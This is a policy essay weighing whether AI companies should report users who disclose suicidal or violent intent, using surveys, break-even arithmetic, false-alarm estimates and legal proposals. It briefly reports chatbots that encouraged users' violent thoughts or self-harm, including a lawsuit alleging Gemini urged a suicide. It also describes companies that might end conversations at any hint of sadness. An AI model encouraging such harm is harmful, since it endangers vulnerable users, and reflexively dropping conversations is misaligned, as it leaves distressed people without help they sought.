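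People can also feel more comfortable disclosing to a chatbot that says it will forget them. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) compared a chatbot that introduced itself as a stranger who would remember nothing with one that introduced itself as a companion who would remember everything. Each participant had two conversations on separate days, one about loneliness and one about hobbies. When the loneliness conversation came first, people were more comfortable disclosing to the stranger. When the hobbies conversation came first, the difference in comfort was not significant, and people enjoyed the companion more.

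So one harmless chat may raise users' comfort about as much as a promise to forget what they say. Someone who has asked ChatGPT for recipes for a year may have stopped wondering who else can read her chats by the time she mentions suicide. Patients rarely have such harmless conversations first, since most appointments are about something that is wrong. This familiarity would weaken deterrence among regular users of a general assistant, though the researchers measured comfort, not disclosure.

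### The experiments that come closest

The closest study to a direct test is *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, a randomised experiment from September 2026. It varied the assurances and warnings in a description of a fictional chatbot. The survey did not ask participants to disclose details of any current crisis, so it can show whether an assurance changes trust or willingness to seek help, but not whether it changes what people reveal. A privacy assurance is also the opposite of a reporting rule, and people may react more strongly to a threat than to reassurance.

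*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) came closer to real use. Computing students completed tasks with an imitation of ChatGPT, first without and then with a panel of privacy notices, and the researchers did not tell them in advance that the study was about privacy. Because the panel always came second, practice could explain any change. The tasks also tested whether students would accidentally paste in sensitive details, which is very different from deciding whether to mention suicide.

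One service has tried real escalation. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (2026) describes a mental health chatbot whose human reviewers could refer cases to clinicians. Suicide risk screens were positive for 13% of 624 adults from the general population and 20.5% of 650 adults with clinical symptoms. Evidently, many people will disclose suicidal thoughts even when humans may step in. But the study had no comparison group without escalation, so we don't know how many more would have disclosed without it. Users are also likely to find clinicians much less frightening than the police.

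### Do AI users know the rule, and whom do they trust?

Patients often learn about the limits of confidentiality from the person treating them, though many therapists don't explain these limits until a threat comes up. A chatbot user has to find them in a privacy policy or read about them in the news. In DuckDuckGo's survey, only a quarter of people knew that the police could subpoena AI conversations. Probably even fewer know that a company may contact the police unprompted, although the survey didn't cover this. Some chatbots make things worse by promising confidentiality, according to some of the people Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed.

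There is fairly good evidence that ignorance of the policies makes deterrence weaker among AI users than among patients, which matches what happened with named HIV reporting. But patients learn about the limits of confidentiality individually, usually from someone who can explain how seldom they apply. AI users may all learn at once from a headline about an arrest, such as the one in Florida. Studies of web searches and Wikipedia reading after surveillance news suggest that such publicity can change behaviour. A patient can also ask her therapist what would lead to a report before she says anything, but a user who asks a chatbot can't be sure that its answer reflects what the company does.

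AI users and patients don't clearly differ in trust. In *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists*, a study of 1,155 university students and 651 American adults, participants were about as concerned about privacy with chatbots as with therapists. But they thought therapists offered more emotional support, which may lead patients to put up with a reporting rule they dislike.

Many users already doubt that their chats are private. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Users rated their agreement that their conversations would stay private at 40 on average, on a scale where 0 meant strong disagreement and 50 was neutral. Yet 47% discussed health with ChatGPT, and about 27% used it for mental health support. Users who share such things despite suspecting that strangers read their chats may not change much when they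 learn that reviewers sometimes do. But they may have had advertisers in mind, and the possibility that a reviewer's report leads to their arrest could still deter them.

### Leaving for another chatbot

Patients who want to change therapists may face a waiting list, and the next therapist works under the same state law. An AI user can open a rival app straight away, or run a model on her own computer, where no company sees what she types.

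The inequality from the HIV comparison shows how much this matters. Take the earlier example, in which telling is worth 2 to her, a report would cost her 20, and she speaks as long as she puts the chance of a report below one in ten. If another chatbot that never reports offers help worth 1.8, she tells the first one only when

2 − 20*p* > 1.8

and that means a chance below one in a hundred. A slightly worse alternative makes her ten times less tolerant of the rule. The first company loses her disclosure, but she still tells a listener of some kind. Easy switching should therefore make the drop on any one service larger than a clinic would see, and the drop in total disclosure smaller.

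Whether that is a good outcome depends on what the other listener does. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations in which a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts to one of 17 chatbots (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*). The chatbot recommended outside help in every conversation, and in all but eight it did so in its first reply. Some of the 17 were models whose developers publish the weights, which lets people run their own copies. So a person who moves to a private model will probably still see a crisis line number.

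The chatbots differed in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. The script had up to ten refusals. The most persistent model kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 of them, while the least persistent usually stopped after the first. In all five comparisons between two versions of the same model, the newer one stopped sooner. Someone who dislikes being steered towards a hotline can therefore find a chatbot from a big company that will drop the subject. The researchers tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add, so a companion app could behave better or much worse. A model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop may also be less careful than the ones they tested.

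There is no good evidence that people switch because of reporting. The only evidence is one reader's comment on Freedenthal's essay and one interview participant who preferred Claude to ChatGPT for privacy reasons. Habit and saved conversations discourage switching, and running a model at home takes some skill. A person who does leave ChatGPT after reading about police referrals could easily end up with a company whose published terms on reporting are broader than OpenAI's.

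*Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) found that 145 of 511 Americans who had ever seen a mental health professional had gone less often since they began using AI for the same purpose. If AI drew them away, a rule that made AI less attractive might return a few of them to therapy. However, in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 16.3% said that AI was their only support, and 70% of those had thought about suicide in the past year. That is only about 23 people, but if a rule deters someone in that position from telling an AI, they may tell no one.

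### Scanning everything, by unclear standards

A patient decides when to disclose something to her therapist, who doesn't hear what she mutters in the car or see what she writes in a notebook. An AI company can scan everything a user types, including fiction, angry email drafts and jokes. Cheon and colleagues compare these conversations with counselling, online posts and private messages. Counsellors hear dangerous thoughts but owe their clients confidentiality, while social media companies scan posts that people wrote for others to read. Chatbot users confide as they would to a counsellor, but companies monitor them in a way designed for public posts.

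AI users also confide in the middle of other things. In chat histories that companion users donated to *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 18.0% of the conversations with the most self-disclosure involved suicidal thoughts and 17.5% involved substance use. Freedenthal's essay on Speaking of Suicide likens chatbots to the diaries and unsent letters in which people have hidden such things. People who confide in a diary usually aren't deciding to tell anyone, so they don't consider the consequences.

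Scanning can therefore deter AI users either more or less than patients. Users who know about it have more to worry about than patients do, because words they never meant as a disclosure can trigger a review. It might even inhibit novelists and people with a dark sense of humour. But nothing on the screen reminds users that a system is checking their words, whereas patients can see the doctor writing. The nearest evidence is the survey in which almost half of monitored American pupils said they held back their true thoughts. But those pupils mostly knew about the software, and school administrators have more everyday power over them than OpenAI has over an adult.

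Unclear thresholds should increase deterrence among people who know the rule. Duty-to-warn laws also confuse therapists, but most are narrower than the grounds AI companies publish for escalation and reporting. A careful user who can't tell what would be reported has to withhold even some things that wouldn't be. Girls in Wisconsin and immigrant families in California were similarly cautious about rules they had misread or mistrusted, but nobody has tested this with chatbots by showing one group a precise rule and another a vague one. A vague rule could also reassure people, since most of us assume such rules apply to other people.

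### Who hears in the end

A therapist who is worried about a patient can ask more questions, see the patient again the next day or agree on a safety plan before she tells anyone else. If she calls the police, she can tell them what the patient is like. A company's reviewer has never met the user and has only the text and the account's history. Being reported by someone who knows so little about them is worse for the many people who turn to AI because they fear being misunderstood.

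Oddly, users don't seem to care much who receives their conversations in general. Tran and colleagues showed each participant 30 short scenarios in which someone had shared the participant's ChatGPT history. They varied the recipient, the purpose and the safeguards at random, and asked how appropriate each use was on a scale from 0 to 100. The safeguards made a difference:

| Change to the scenario | Effect on rated appropriateness | Could it be chance? |
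|---|---|---|
| Users not told, instead of asked for consent | −4.2 | Very unlikely |
| Identifying details left in | −2.0 | Very unlikely |
| Conversations not anonymised | −1.4 | Unlikely |
| Purpose is fighting terrorism, instead of improving the service | −1.4 | Yes |
| Recipient is a government agency, instead of a hospital | −0.2 | Yes |

A police referral that the company had never mentioned would lack all three safeguards. By these estimates, its rating would be about 34, compared with 41 for the same conversation shared with consent and without names. If the company had told users beforehand, the rating would be about 38, because participants minded being informed only slightly more than being asked for consent.

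These results are too weak to show that people don't mind the police. The scenarios called the recipient "a government agency" and described no consequences for the user. A scenario in which officers came to the user's door at night might have produced very different answers. Participants also disliked nearly every kind of sharing, with an average rating of 37.6, which left little room for one recipient to rate worse than another. The estimate for fighting terrorism is as large as the one for anonymity, but it is less precise because the researchers spread their scenarios over eight purposes.

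Alerts to relatives raise another difficulty, because many users keep their chatbot use secret. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a national study of Americans aged 12 to 21, in which 63% of those who asked chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody they did so. A parent who receives an alert learns about both the danger and the chatbot use, whereas one who hears from a school counsellor learns only about the danger, since seeing the counsellor was probably not much of a secret.

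### The case for a small effect

Most users may never learn that the rule exists. Known police referrals are so rare that very few people will hear of one from a friend, and hardly anybody reads terms of use. Suppose one in ten at-risk users knows that an AI company may report them, and a quarter of those hold back. Then 2.5% of at-risk users would stay silent or go elsewhere because of the rule.

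People in acute danger may also be too distressed to think about a reporting policy. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) retells the story of a software engineer whose suicidal thoughts were so intense that she set an alarm for every three minutes and tried only to survive until the next one. When she could bear it no longer, she showed ChatGPT her suicide note, and she credits its reply with saving her life. It seems unlikely that she looked up OpenAI's referral criteria first.

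This second argument is weaker than the first. Suicidal people do weigh consequences, as the therapy clients and soldiers who hid their thoughts show. A person can also decide while calm what to tell a chatbot, then stick to that decision out of habit during a crisis. Crisis may explain why some people ignore a rule they know, but we can't assume everyone in crisis will ignore it.

A small percentage can still be a lot of people. In October 2025, roughly 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 2.5% of them would be 30,000 people.

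## When would reporting AI users prevent more harm than it causes?

A rule that deters 30,000 suicidal people from disclosing can still do more good than harm if the people who still disclose get enough extra help to make up for it. How many people a rule can deter before it does more harm than good depends mostly on how much disclosure helped before the rule existed. For suicide, disclosure seems to have helped a fair amount, so the rule can deter relatively few people. For planned violence, it probably helped very little, so a rule could deter most of the people who would have disclosed a plan and still save lives. But reviewers would have to distinguish people planning violence from users who are only angry.

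### How much silence can a rule afford?

Let *d*₀ be the share of at-risk users who disclose the danger when there is no reporting rule, and *d*₁ the share who disclose it under the rule. Let *b*₀ and *b*₁ be the harm that an average disclosure averts without the rule and with it. Multiplying *d* by *b* gives the harm averted per at-risk user. If *M* is the harm that mistaken referrals cause, also per at-risk user, the rule helps when

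*d*₁*b*₁ > *d*₀*b*₀ + *M*

Suppose for the moment that mistakes do no harm. Dividing both sides by *d*₀*b*₁ then gives

*d*₁/*d*₀ > *b*₀/*b*₁

so the rule helps as long as disclosure falls by less than 1 − *b*₀/*b*₁. Two invented cases show how widely this limit can vary:

| | Talking already helps | Talking alone does little |
|---|---|---|
| Harm averted per disclosure without the rule (*b*₀) | 0.10 | 0.02 |
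| Harm averted per disclosure with the rule (*b*₁) | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Largest fall in disclosure the rule can afford | 17% | 90% |
| Disclosures it can lose out of 400 | About 67 | About 360 |

A value of 0.10 means that ten disclosures avert one death or serious injury. The real values must be far lower, but the limit depends only on the ratio of *b*₀ to *b*₁.

The condition is too strict in one respect, because it assumes that people who stop telling the chatbot get no help elsewhere. Some will tell a friend or another chatbot instead. If whatever they do instead averts *c* on average, disclosure can fall by up to (*b*₁ − *b*₀)/(*b*₁ − *c*) before reporting causes more harm than it prevents. Where talking already helps, a *c* of 0.05 raises this limit from 17% to 29%.

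It is too lenient in another respect, because it treats all disclosures as equally valuable. Suppose ten of the 400 come from people in mortal danger, and the rule deters five of them from disclosing. Disclosure falls by about 1%, but half of the chances to save a life are lost. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, the people with the most markers of risk were the least keen on escalation, so a small fall in the total could easily hide a loss of this kind.

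### Suicide and planned violence

Talking to a chatbot probably already helps suicidal users. Miers and Yeh write in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that 30 of more than 1,000 people in a study of Replika, a companion chatbot, said it had helped them avoid suicide. Those users were judging what would otherwise have happened, so the number is uncertain. Still, chatbots already recommend crisis lines to suicidal users, and nobody knows how much more a forced intervention would help.

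Disclosure could easily fall by more than the 17% limit. Among National Guard members who answered the same kind of question twice, disclosure of suicidal thoughts was about a third lower when an answer could lead to a referral, even though the referral was only to mental health staff. If AI users reacted the same way and all of them knew about the reporting rule, it would do net harm. If only one in ten knew, disclosure would fall by 3% or 4%, well below the limit. The rule would start to do net harm once about half of users knew about it. Uncomfortably, this means a company can improve the balance of benefit and harm by keeping users unaware of the rule, at least until news coverage of an arrest reveals it.

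Talking to a chatbot may do nothing to prevent planned violence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. When these users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged the thoughts in a third of cases. When they disclosed suicidal thoughts, it often acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases it encouraged self-harm. The sample included only people who had reportedly been harmed, so ordinary users should fare better. But where a chatbot encourages such thoughts, *b*₀ is below zero and almost any competent intervention would be an improvement. The first step in such cases is to fix the chatbot, which doesn't require reporting the user to anyone.

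It is less clear how much harm a police referral prevents. Officers who hear of a named victim and a loaded gun can do a lot within the hour, but if they hear about violent fantasies eight months before an attack, they may find no crime and no reason to come back. The 0.20 in the table is plausible only for users who are close to acting.

The arithmetic also leaves out who bears the risk. A suicidal user who stays silent bears much of it herself, while a gunman's intended victims had no say in what he told a chatbot or in what the company did about it. Many people would accept a bigger loss of privacy and more lost disclosures to protect those victims.

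But most people who type something violent are not planning violence. A man frightened by his own thoughts about hurting his wife may be much better off for talking about them, and a visit from the police could end his marriage or lose him his job. His case is like that of the suicidal users, because talking already helps. A reporting rule for planned violence can still prevent more harm than it causes if disclosure by planners falls by 90%, but not if disclosure by people like him falls that much.

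### Why most alarms are false

Telling the two apart is hard because real attackers are so rare. Suppose that one user in 100,000 is dangerous. A detector catches 90% of dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Human reviewers then refer 90% of the correctly flagged users to the police, along with 1% of the wrongly flagged ones. These figures are invented, and probably kind to the company. With ten million users, they work out like this:

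| | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Referred to the police | 81 | About 100 | 45% |

If a detector wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless users, more than 99% of its flags are wrong, because harmless users vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Human review greatly improves accuracy, but 55% of the referrals are still mistaken. The system also misses 19 of the 100 dangerous users.

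The accuracy of referrals depends heavily on how alert the reviewers are. If they let through 5% of the false flags instead of 1%, the police get 500 mistaken referrals, and only 14% of all referrals are correct.

A reporting rule can prevent more harm than it causes even if most referrals are mistaken. Suppose that each correct referral averts 0.20 deaths and each mistaken one does a twentieth as much harm, because it usually leads only to an awkward conversation. Then 81 correct referrals avert about 16 deaths, and 100 mistaken ones do harm equal to one death. With those numbers of referrals, the rule would cause more harm than it prevents only if a mistaken referral did more than about 80% as much harm as a correct one does good. That seems unlikely on average, though it will be true in some cases where the police arrest or shoot someone.

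Deterrence can also make referrals less accurate. If half of the dangerous users keep quiet while people who are joking or writing fiction don't change their behavior, correct referrals drop to about 40, mistaken ones stay at 100, and only 29% of referrals are correct. Accuracy could instead rise if harmless users became careful and attackers did not. But people with something to hide have more reason to follow news of arrests, so accuracy seems more likely to fall.

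Suicidal thoughts are common, so a flag for them will often be correct, but few of the people who have them die by suicide. Freedenthal puts the figure at 0.3% a year for people who seriously consider it. At that rate, a company that sent police to all of them would reach more than 300 people who would have survived the year for each one who would have died.

### Should the law make companies act?

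American law allows AI companies to report a planned murder but doesn't require them to. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, the law professor Lior (2026) suggests giving them a narrow version of the therapist's duty to protect. It would apply to conversations that automated systems had already flagged as dangerous, and courts would settle its limits case by case.

Lior argues that a duty to warn would suit AI companies better than it suits therapists. A therapist who warns a victim breaks a promise of confidentiality, while an AI company has made no comparable promise, so the duty conflicts with less. This is a good legal argument, but users decide what to type based on what they believe, and they confide as though the promise existed. Weak legal confidentiality therefore doesn't reduce the number of disclosures lost when users learn that the company made no such promise.

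Her example of *Gavalas v. Google* is harder to answer. In March 2026 a father sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son to kill himself so that he and the chatbot could be together. According to the complaint, the company's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks, and nobody restricted it. If that is right, Google had ample warning and took none of the available steps, some of which would not have involved anyone outside the company. A duty to protect users could have required Google to limit the account, which a duty to report would not have done.

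Lior raises most of the objections herself. Even trained therapists are bad at predicting violence, and many conversations with an AI name no victim. A broad duty might lead companies to monitor users more closely, or to stop monitoring them so that nobody could accuse them of knowing about a threat, though she expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as a defense. She also warns that human oversight of other technologies has proved fragile over time, which matters a great deal if accuracy can fall from 45% to 14% because reviewers get careless. The therapists' duty is also a doubtful model, since the one large study of its effect on homicides found an increase.

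British Columbia, where the Tumbler Ridge attack took place, wants a legal requirement to report violent content to police. Its attorney general welcomed Bill C-34 in June but said it lacked this requirement, which the province had asked for, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September the province sued OpenAI in California, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. The lawsuit relies on a duty to warn that no court has ever applied to an AI company, as Parminder Kumar Sharma (2026) points out in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. Days after the province sued, the attorney general said she had asked the federal government to amend the criminal law to hold AI accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

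The province has a strong case. OpenAI's staff had already read the attacker's messages, so a duty to report them would have required no new scanning. An American company decided whether to report them, and no Canadian regulator could examine that decision. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, makes this complaint central to its argument for new rules. But "violent content" covers a vast amount of fiction, history homework and angry venting, and a company that had to report all of it would overwhelm the police. OpenAI also says it would now refer the account it banned in 2025, so a law written with that account in mind would mainly change what other companies do.

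A tipline might keep the police out of doubtful cases. In *Closing the Reporting Gap*, Van Dort proposes that companies report threats flagged by their algorithms to a central tipline, where experts would decide which reports to pass to the police. She takes the idea from the American system for child abuse images, which requires companies to report images they find but not to search for them. She accepts that a police visit can startle people and end badly, and hopes that expert screening would make such visits rarer.

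The comparison with abuse images is limited because an image can be illegal in itself, whereas a threat has to be interpreted. If companies forwarded every flag in the invented example, the tipline would receive about 10,090 reports, of which 90 would concern dangerous people. Under the model Van Dort borrows, each report would contain the whole flagged communication and identify the user. Cheon and colleagues cite research on the existing tipline, which found that reports had quality problems and that police could not keep up with them. Outside experts could still help with borderline cases after a company's own reviewers had removed the obvious mistakes.

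### Would a duty make companies report too much?

Opponents of a reporting duty worry about how companies would respond. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, the Canadian law professor Geist (2026) argues that a company can't find dangerous conversations without monitoring private ones, and that chatbot prompts deserve the same protection as emails or web searches. He recalls that when Canada proposed compulsory monitoring and rapid reporting to police in 2021, critics warned that it would encourage platforms to report too much.

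The comparison with email is imperfect because an email provider only carries messages between other people. An AI company's product writes half of the conversation, and its half is sometimes the more harmful one, so the company bears more responsibility for where the conversation leads. The large companies already scan conversations, but a duty to report would make it harder for them to stop.

In May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which it cannot read users' conversations with its AI, because they are processed in hardware the company cannot access. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, welcomes this kind of protection but notes that a provider that cannot see a conversation cannot step in to prevent harm. In the break-even condition, such a service should keep disclosure as high as possible but hold *b*₁ at *b*₀. That trade-off is reasonable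 for suicidal users if the chatbot responds well, but bad for people whom a user is planning to attack.

Christakis objects more to how companies decide on referrals than to referrals themselves. Companies make these decisions privately and in large numbers, under emergency rules written for email. He cites an armed police call-out in Strasbourg as one example of what is at stake. A defender of referrals can accept these objections and conclude that companies should publish their criteria and results. Secrecy is a reason to doubt that the current system works well, but it doesn't show that a more open system would do harm.

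Canada has chosen roughly this course. Geist (2026), in *Everything All At Once*, approves of Bill C-34 because it requires companies to be open about police referrals but doesn't require them to make any. A review after five years would recommend whether to add that requirement, which is a long wait after a massacre. The figures would also answer only half of the question, because a count of notifications doesn't show how many people stopped disclosing risk.

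Other critics think even this bill goes too far. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), a Canadian civil liberties group, wants Parliament to reject it and enforce existing criminal law instead. Its vice-president, Luke Neilson, argues in an article for the Epoch Times that the bill's vague duties and its penalties of up to 3% of global revenue will push companies to pass false alarms to the police as a precaution. He expects this to make users censor themselves on subjects such as terrorism, literature and mental health.

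Neilson overstates what the bill requires. He reads it as making companies refer conversations to crisis services, possibly including the police, but the text has the chatbot direct the user to a service, which won't know about her unless she contacts it. A company could also truthfully say that it has no criteria for calling the police. Neilson is right, though, that companies have an incentive to report more users. With or without the bill, the company that reported the fewest users would look the worst after another attack, and British Columbia's lawsuit shows that it might also be sued.

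Liability could lead to a different kind of overreaction. Miers and Yeh argue that a company that could be held liable for any suicide linked to its chatbot will recommend the 988 crisis line at the first hint of sadness, or end the conversation. Users would feel dismissed and say less, or move to places with less oversight. They point to social media, where companies under pressure from regulators restrict or forbid discussion of suicide. Miers and Yeh want lawmakers to consider shielding AI companies from liability so that the companies keep improving how their chatbots respond.

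A full liability shield would protect negligent companies as well as careful ones, and the *Gavalas* complaint suggests why that is a poor idea. It would be better to protect only companies that have a sound policy and follow it. The NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 988 and 911* proposes something close to this: providers would have to publish a policy on violent threats and would be accountable for following it in good faith. They would have no general duty to monitor users, and would refer someone only after human review had found a credible, specific and imminent threat. Varadarajan and colleagues also found that chatbot users seem content with crisis resources if the reply acknowledges them first.

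### What each step would probably do

No study has measured how AI users react to any of these steps. The table gives rough guesses at how many at-risk users would hold back if they knew about each step, along with the closest available evidence.

| Step | Share who would hold back | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources | Under 5% | Chatbot users ranked them highly when an acknowledgement came first |
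| Human review | 5% to 15% | People who thought a person was listening felt more judged |
| Alert to a chosen contact | Under 5% of those who name one | None |
| Alert to a parent | 10% to 30% of teenagers | 72% would return to a doctor who promised full confidentiality, 62% if there were exceptions |
| Police, for threats to others | 10% to 40% | None that is close |
| Police, for self-harm | 30% to 50% | A third fewer disclosed when a referral to mental health staff was possible |

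Offering crisis resources should easily prevent more harm than it causes, because it deters little disclosure and helps some people. But if a chatbot breaks off the conversation whenever someone writes "suicide", users could learn to hint instead, and these systems handle hints worst. Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes a test in which a chatbot treated a remark about wondering about death as a philosophical question and offered no help.

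Human review helps a user only if it leads to further action. If a reviewer reads about her despair and closes the file, *b*₁ still equals *b*₀, and the company has lost some disclosures for no gain. Review justifies those lost disclosures only when it makes later steps more accurate, as when it raises the share of correct alarms from 0.9% to 45%. That is a good reason to reserve reviewers for decisions about involving the police and to send most distressed users an automatic reply.

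Alerting a contact the user has chosen probably has the best balance of benefit to harm. People who dislike the idea don't sign up, and for those who do, a friend who can visit may help more than a hotline number. Lior suggests that even adults might have to name an emergency contact before using an AI. More users would then have a contact, but naming one would no longer be voluntary. People with nobody they trust would have to name someone they don't, and would then be careful about what they typed.

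Parent alerts will prevent more harm than they cause in some homes but do far more harm than good in others, so a teenager should be able to name another adult to receive them.

Police referral for threats to others probably prevents more harm than it causes by deterring disclosure, as long as it is confined to people who seem close to acting. Looser criteria cover more users like the man frightened by his own thoughts, who are helped by talking and harmed by a referral. OpenAI's 2026 change, which dropped the need for an explicit target, means or time, may therefore have increased the harm its rule causes as well as the number of users it covers. On these guesses, police referral for self-harm seems to cause more harm than it prevents, because it would deter the most people from disclosing risk and its benefit is the least certain.

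### Rules that frighten people less

Companies could deter fewer users from disclosing risk without giving up referrals, mainly by reporting fewer harmless people and making every report less damaging. Publishing the criteria for a referral is the measure critics and supporters most often agree on. Cheon and colleagues would let a company keep secret how its detector works, as long as it published its conditions for a referral and the facts it looks for.

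Publishing a reporting rule might at first lead more users to keep quiet about risk. Suppose a tenth of at-risk users know a rule exists and a third of those hold back, so about 3% of all at-risk users stay silent. If the company explains the rule so well that half of at-risk users know it, but only a tenth of those hold back, 5% stay silent. Publishing is still the better policy, because the 3% lasts only until a well-publicised arrest, when everybody learns that some rule exists but not what it is. If a third of them hold back, the share who stay silent will be far more than 5%. Users are also entitled to know who may read what they write.

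Many people who type their plans into a chatbot are not being careful, and an attacker careful enough to study the reporting criteria and leave out revealing details could just as easily use a private model.

Warning the user before escalating gives her a chance to explain herself. *AB 1988* (2026), an April analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version of a bill that shows how this might work. When a user of a companion chatbot first said something that reasonably indicated a wish to harm herself or others, the chatbot would acknowledge her distress, point her to the 988 crisis line, and warn her that a second such statement within 72 hours would pause the conversation. The pause would last until a human moderator had read the exchange, decided what to do and recorded why. The company could not describe the pause as a punishment.

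For a joker or a novelist, such a warning is ideal, because it clears up the misunderstanding before anyone else gets involved. For a suicidal user it could backfire, because it tells her which words will end the conversation. Most of the domestic violence victims who heard a comparable warning from a listener changed what they said. If she does repeat herself late at night, she has to wait for a moderator before she can go on talking to the one listener she had chosen. About 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, so if one in ten of them triggered a pause, moderators would have 120,000 conversations a week to read. The bill also let each company decide whether to notify contacts or the authorities afterwards, which is what a frightened user would most want to know.

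Warnings make more sense for threats that are worrying but not imminent. Someone planning to act within the hour should get no warning, since it would only prompt him to act sooner. Cheon and colleagues would handle most non-imminent threats through warnings, account restrictions and pointers to counselling, and involve the police only in the rest. Few services exist for people drawn to violence, though that may change. According to The Express Tribune (2026), ThroughLine, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hire to connect users at risk with crisis support, is exploring a similar route for people drawn to violent extremism.

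Sending less data makes a report less damaging. Cheon and colleagues propose that companies give police only the relevant excerpts and whatever they need to identify the user, and that officers go through the courts for anything more. A user whose year of chats also covers an affair, an abortion or her immigration status has good reason to want this limit, even if she would never threaten anybody. They also want a judge to approve any use of the conversation to punish the user for the words themselves, as American law already requires before prosecutors use certain addiction treatment records against a patient. The judge could ask whether the user had done anything beyond writing the messages. This rule would have mattered a good deal to the woman arrested in Florida. It should reduce safety very little, because police would be just as free to prevent an attack.

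Keeping the police out of self-harm cases is the most valuable of these choices, because it removes the consequence that suicidal people fear most, and nobody has shown that involving the police helps. A company would still need an exception for someone who has already taken an overdose, and a rule for users who are a danger to both themselves and others. One of the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied believed that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die, and then died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. A promise never to call the police about self-harm should not cover threats like the one to the employees, and the company should tell users this before they rely on the promise.

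## How could a chilling effect on AI users be measured?

A trial with a few thousand people at risk could show whether a reporting rule makes them disclose less, if an AI company let researchers vary what it tells users about the rule. Companies can more easily compare the number of flagged conversations before and after a rule takes effect, but that number also changes for reasons other than fear of being reported.

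### Why a fall in flagged conversations proves little

Leaving false alarms aside, the number of users a company flags depends on four factors:

flagged users = *N* × *u* × *d* × *s*

*N* is the number of people at risk, and *u* is the share of them who use the service. *d* is the share of those users who disclose the danger, and *s* is the share of disclosures that the company's system detects. Suppose a million people have suicidal thoughts, 30% of them use an assistant, 40% of those users disclose the thoughts to it, and the system detects 80% of the disclosures. The company then flags 96,000 people.

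If a reporting rule cuts *d* from 40% to 36%, the company flags 86,400 people. It would flag the same number if *d* stayed at 40% but suicidal thoughts became 10% less common, a tenth of these users moved to a cheaper rival, or a new detector caught 72% of disclosures instead of 80%. A better detector could also hide the deterrence, because if it caught 89% of disclosures, the company would still flag about 96,000 people even though 12,000 fewer disclosed.

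A company can partly solve this problem by running one frozen version of its detector over conversations from both periods. But frightened users also change their words. Someone who used to write that she wanted to kill herself may now write that she is tired of everything, and the frozen detector may miss it. In that case *s* has fallen because of the rule. To catch this, people would have to read a sample of conversations that the detector did not flag. A purely random sample would contain too few relevant cases, because OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 15 in 10,000. Researchers would do better to sample heavily from conversations that the detector scored just below its threshold.

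A new chatbot model can also change *d*, since people may disclose more to a chatbot that responds warmly or asks a good question.

### What happened after the surveillance revelations

Researchers faced similar problems in 2013. That June, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden about PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency obtained data from Google, Microsoft and other companies. The surveillance was not new, so any sudden change in behaviour would have come from people learning about it.

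Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked at whether people stopped reading about terrorism on Wikipedia. He took the terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media and matched them to 48 English articles, such as "dirty bomb" and "car bomb". He then added up their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. His method, an interrupted time series, fits one trend line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

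views = β₀ + β₁(month) + β₂(after June 2013) + β₃(months since June 2013) + error

β₂ is the sudden jump or drop at the event, and β₃ is the change in the trend. Penney found an immediate drop of more than 30%. The article on Hamas had two huge spikes during wars in Gaza, and without it the drop was just under 25%. Views of the remaining articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month and now fell by about 26,000 a month.

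How much of the drop came from surveillance depends on what would have happened without it. Penney narrowed the set to the 30 articles that raters found most sensitive, whose views fell by 26%, and compared them with other articles:

| Comparison | Its own fall in June 2013 | Extra fall in the sensitive articles |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on infrastructure, such as bridges and airports | 2% | 24 points |
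| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | 11 points |
| Articles on security agencies | 19% | 7 points |

Penney describes the 19% fall as not statistically significant, but his table gives it a *p*-value of 0.010, which is significant by the usual standard. When he adjusted for the similarity between one month's views and the next, the security articles' fall shrank to 7% and the gap grew to 18 points. He didn't test whether the gap was significant. Judging by his standard errors, and treating the two groups as independent, the gap could be due to chance with or without this adjustment.

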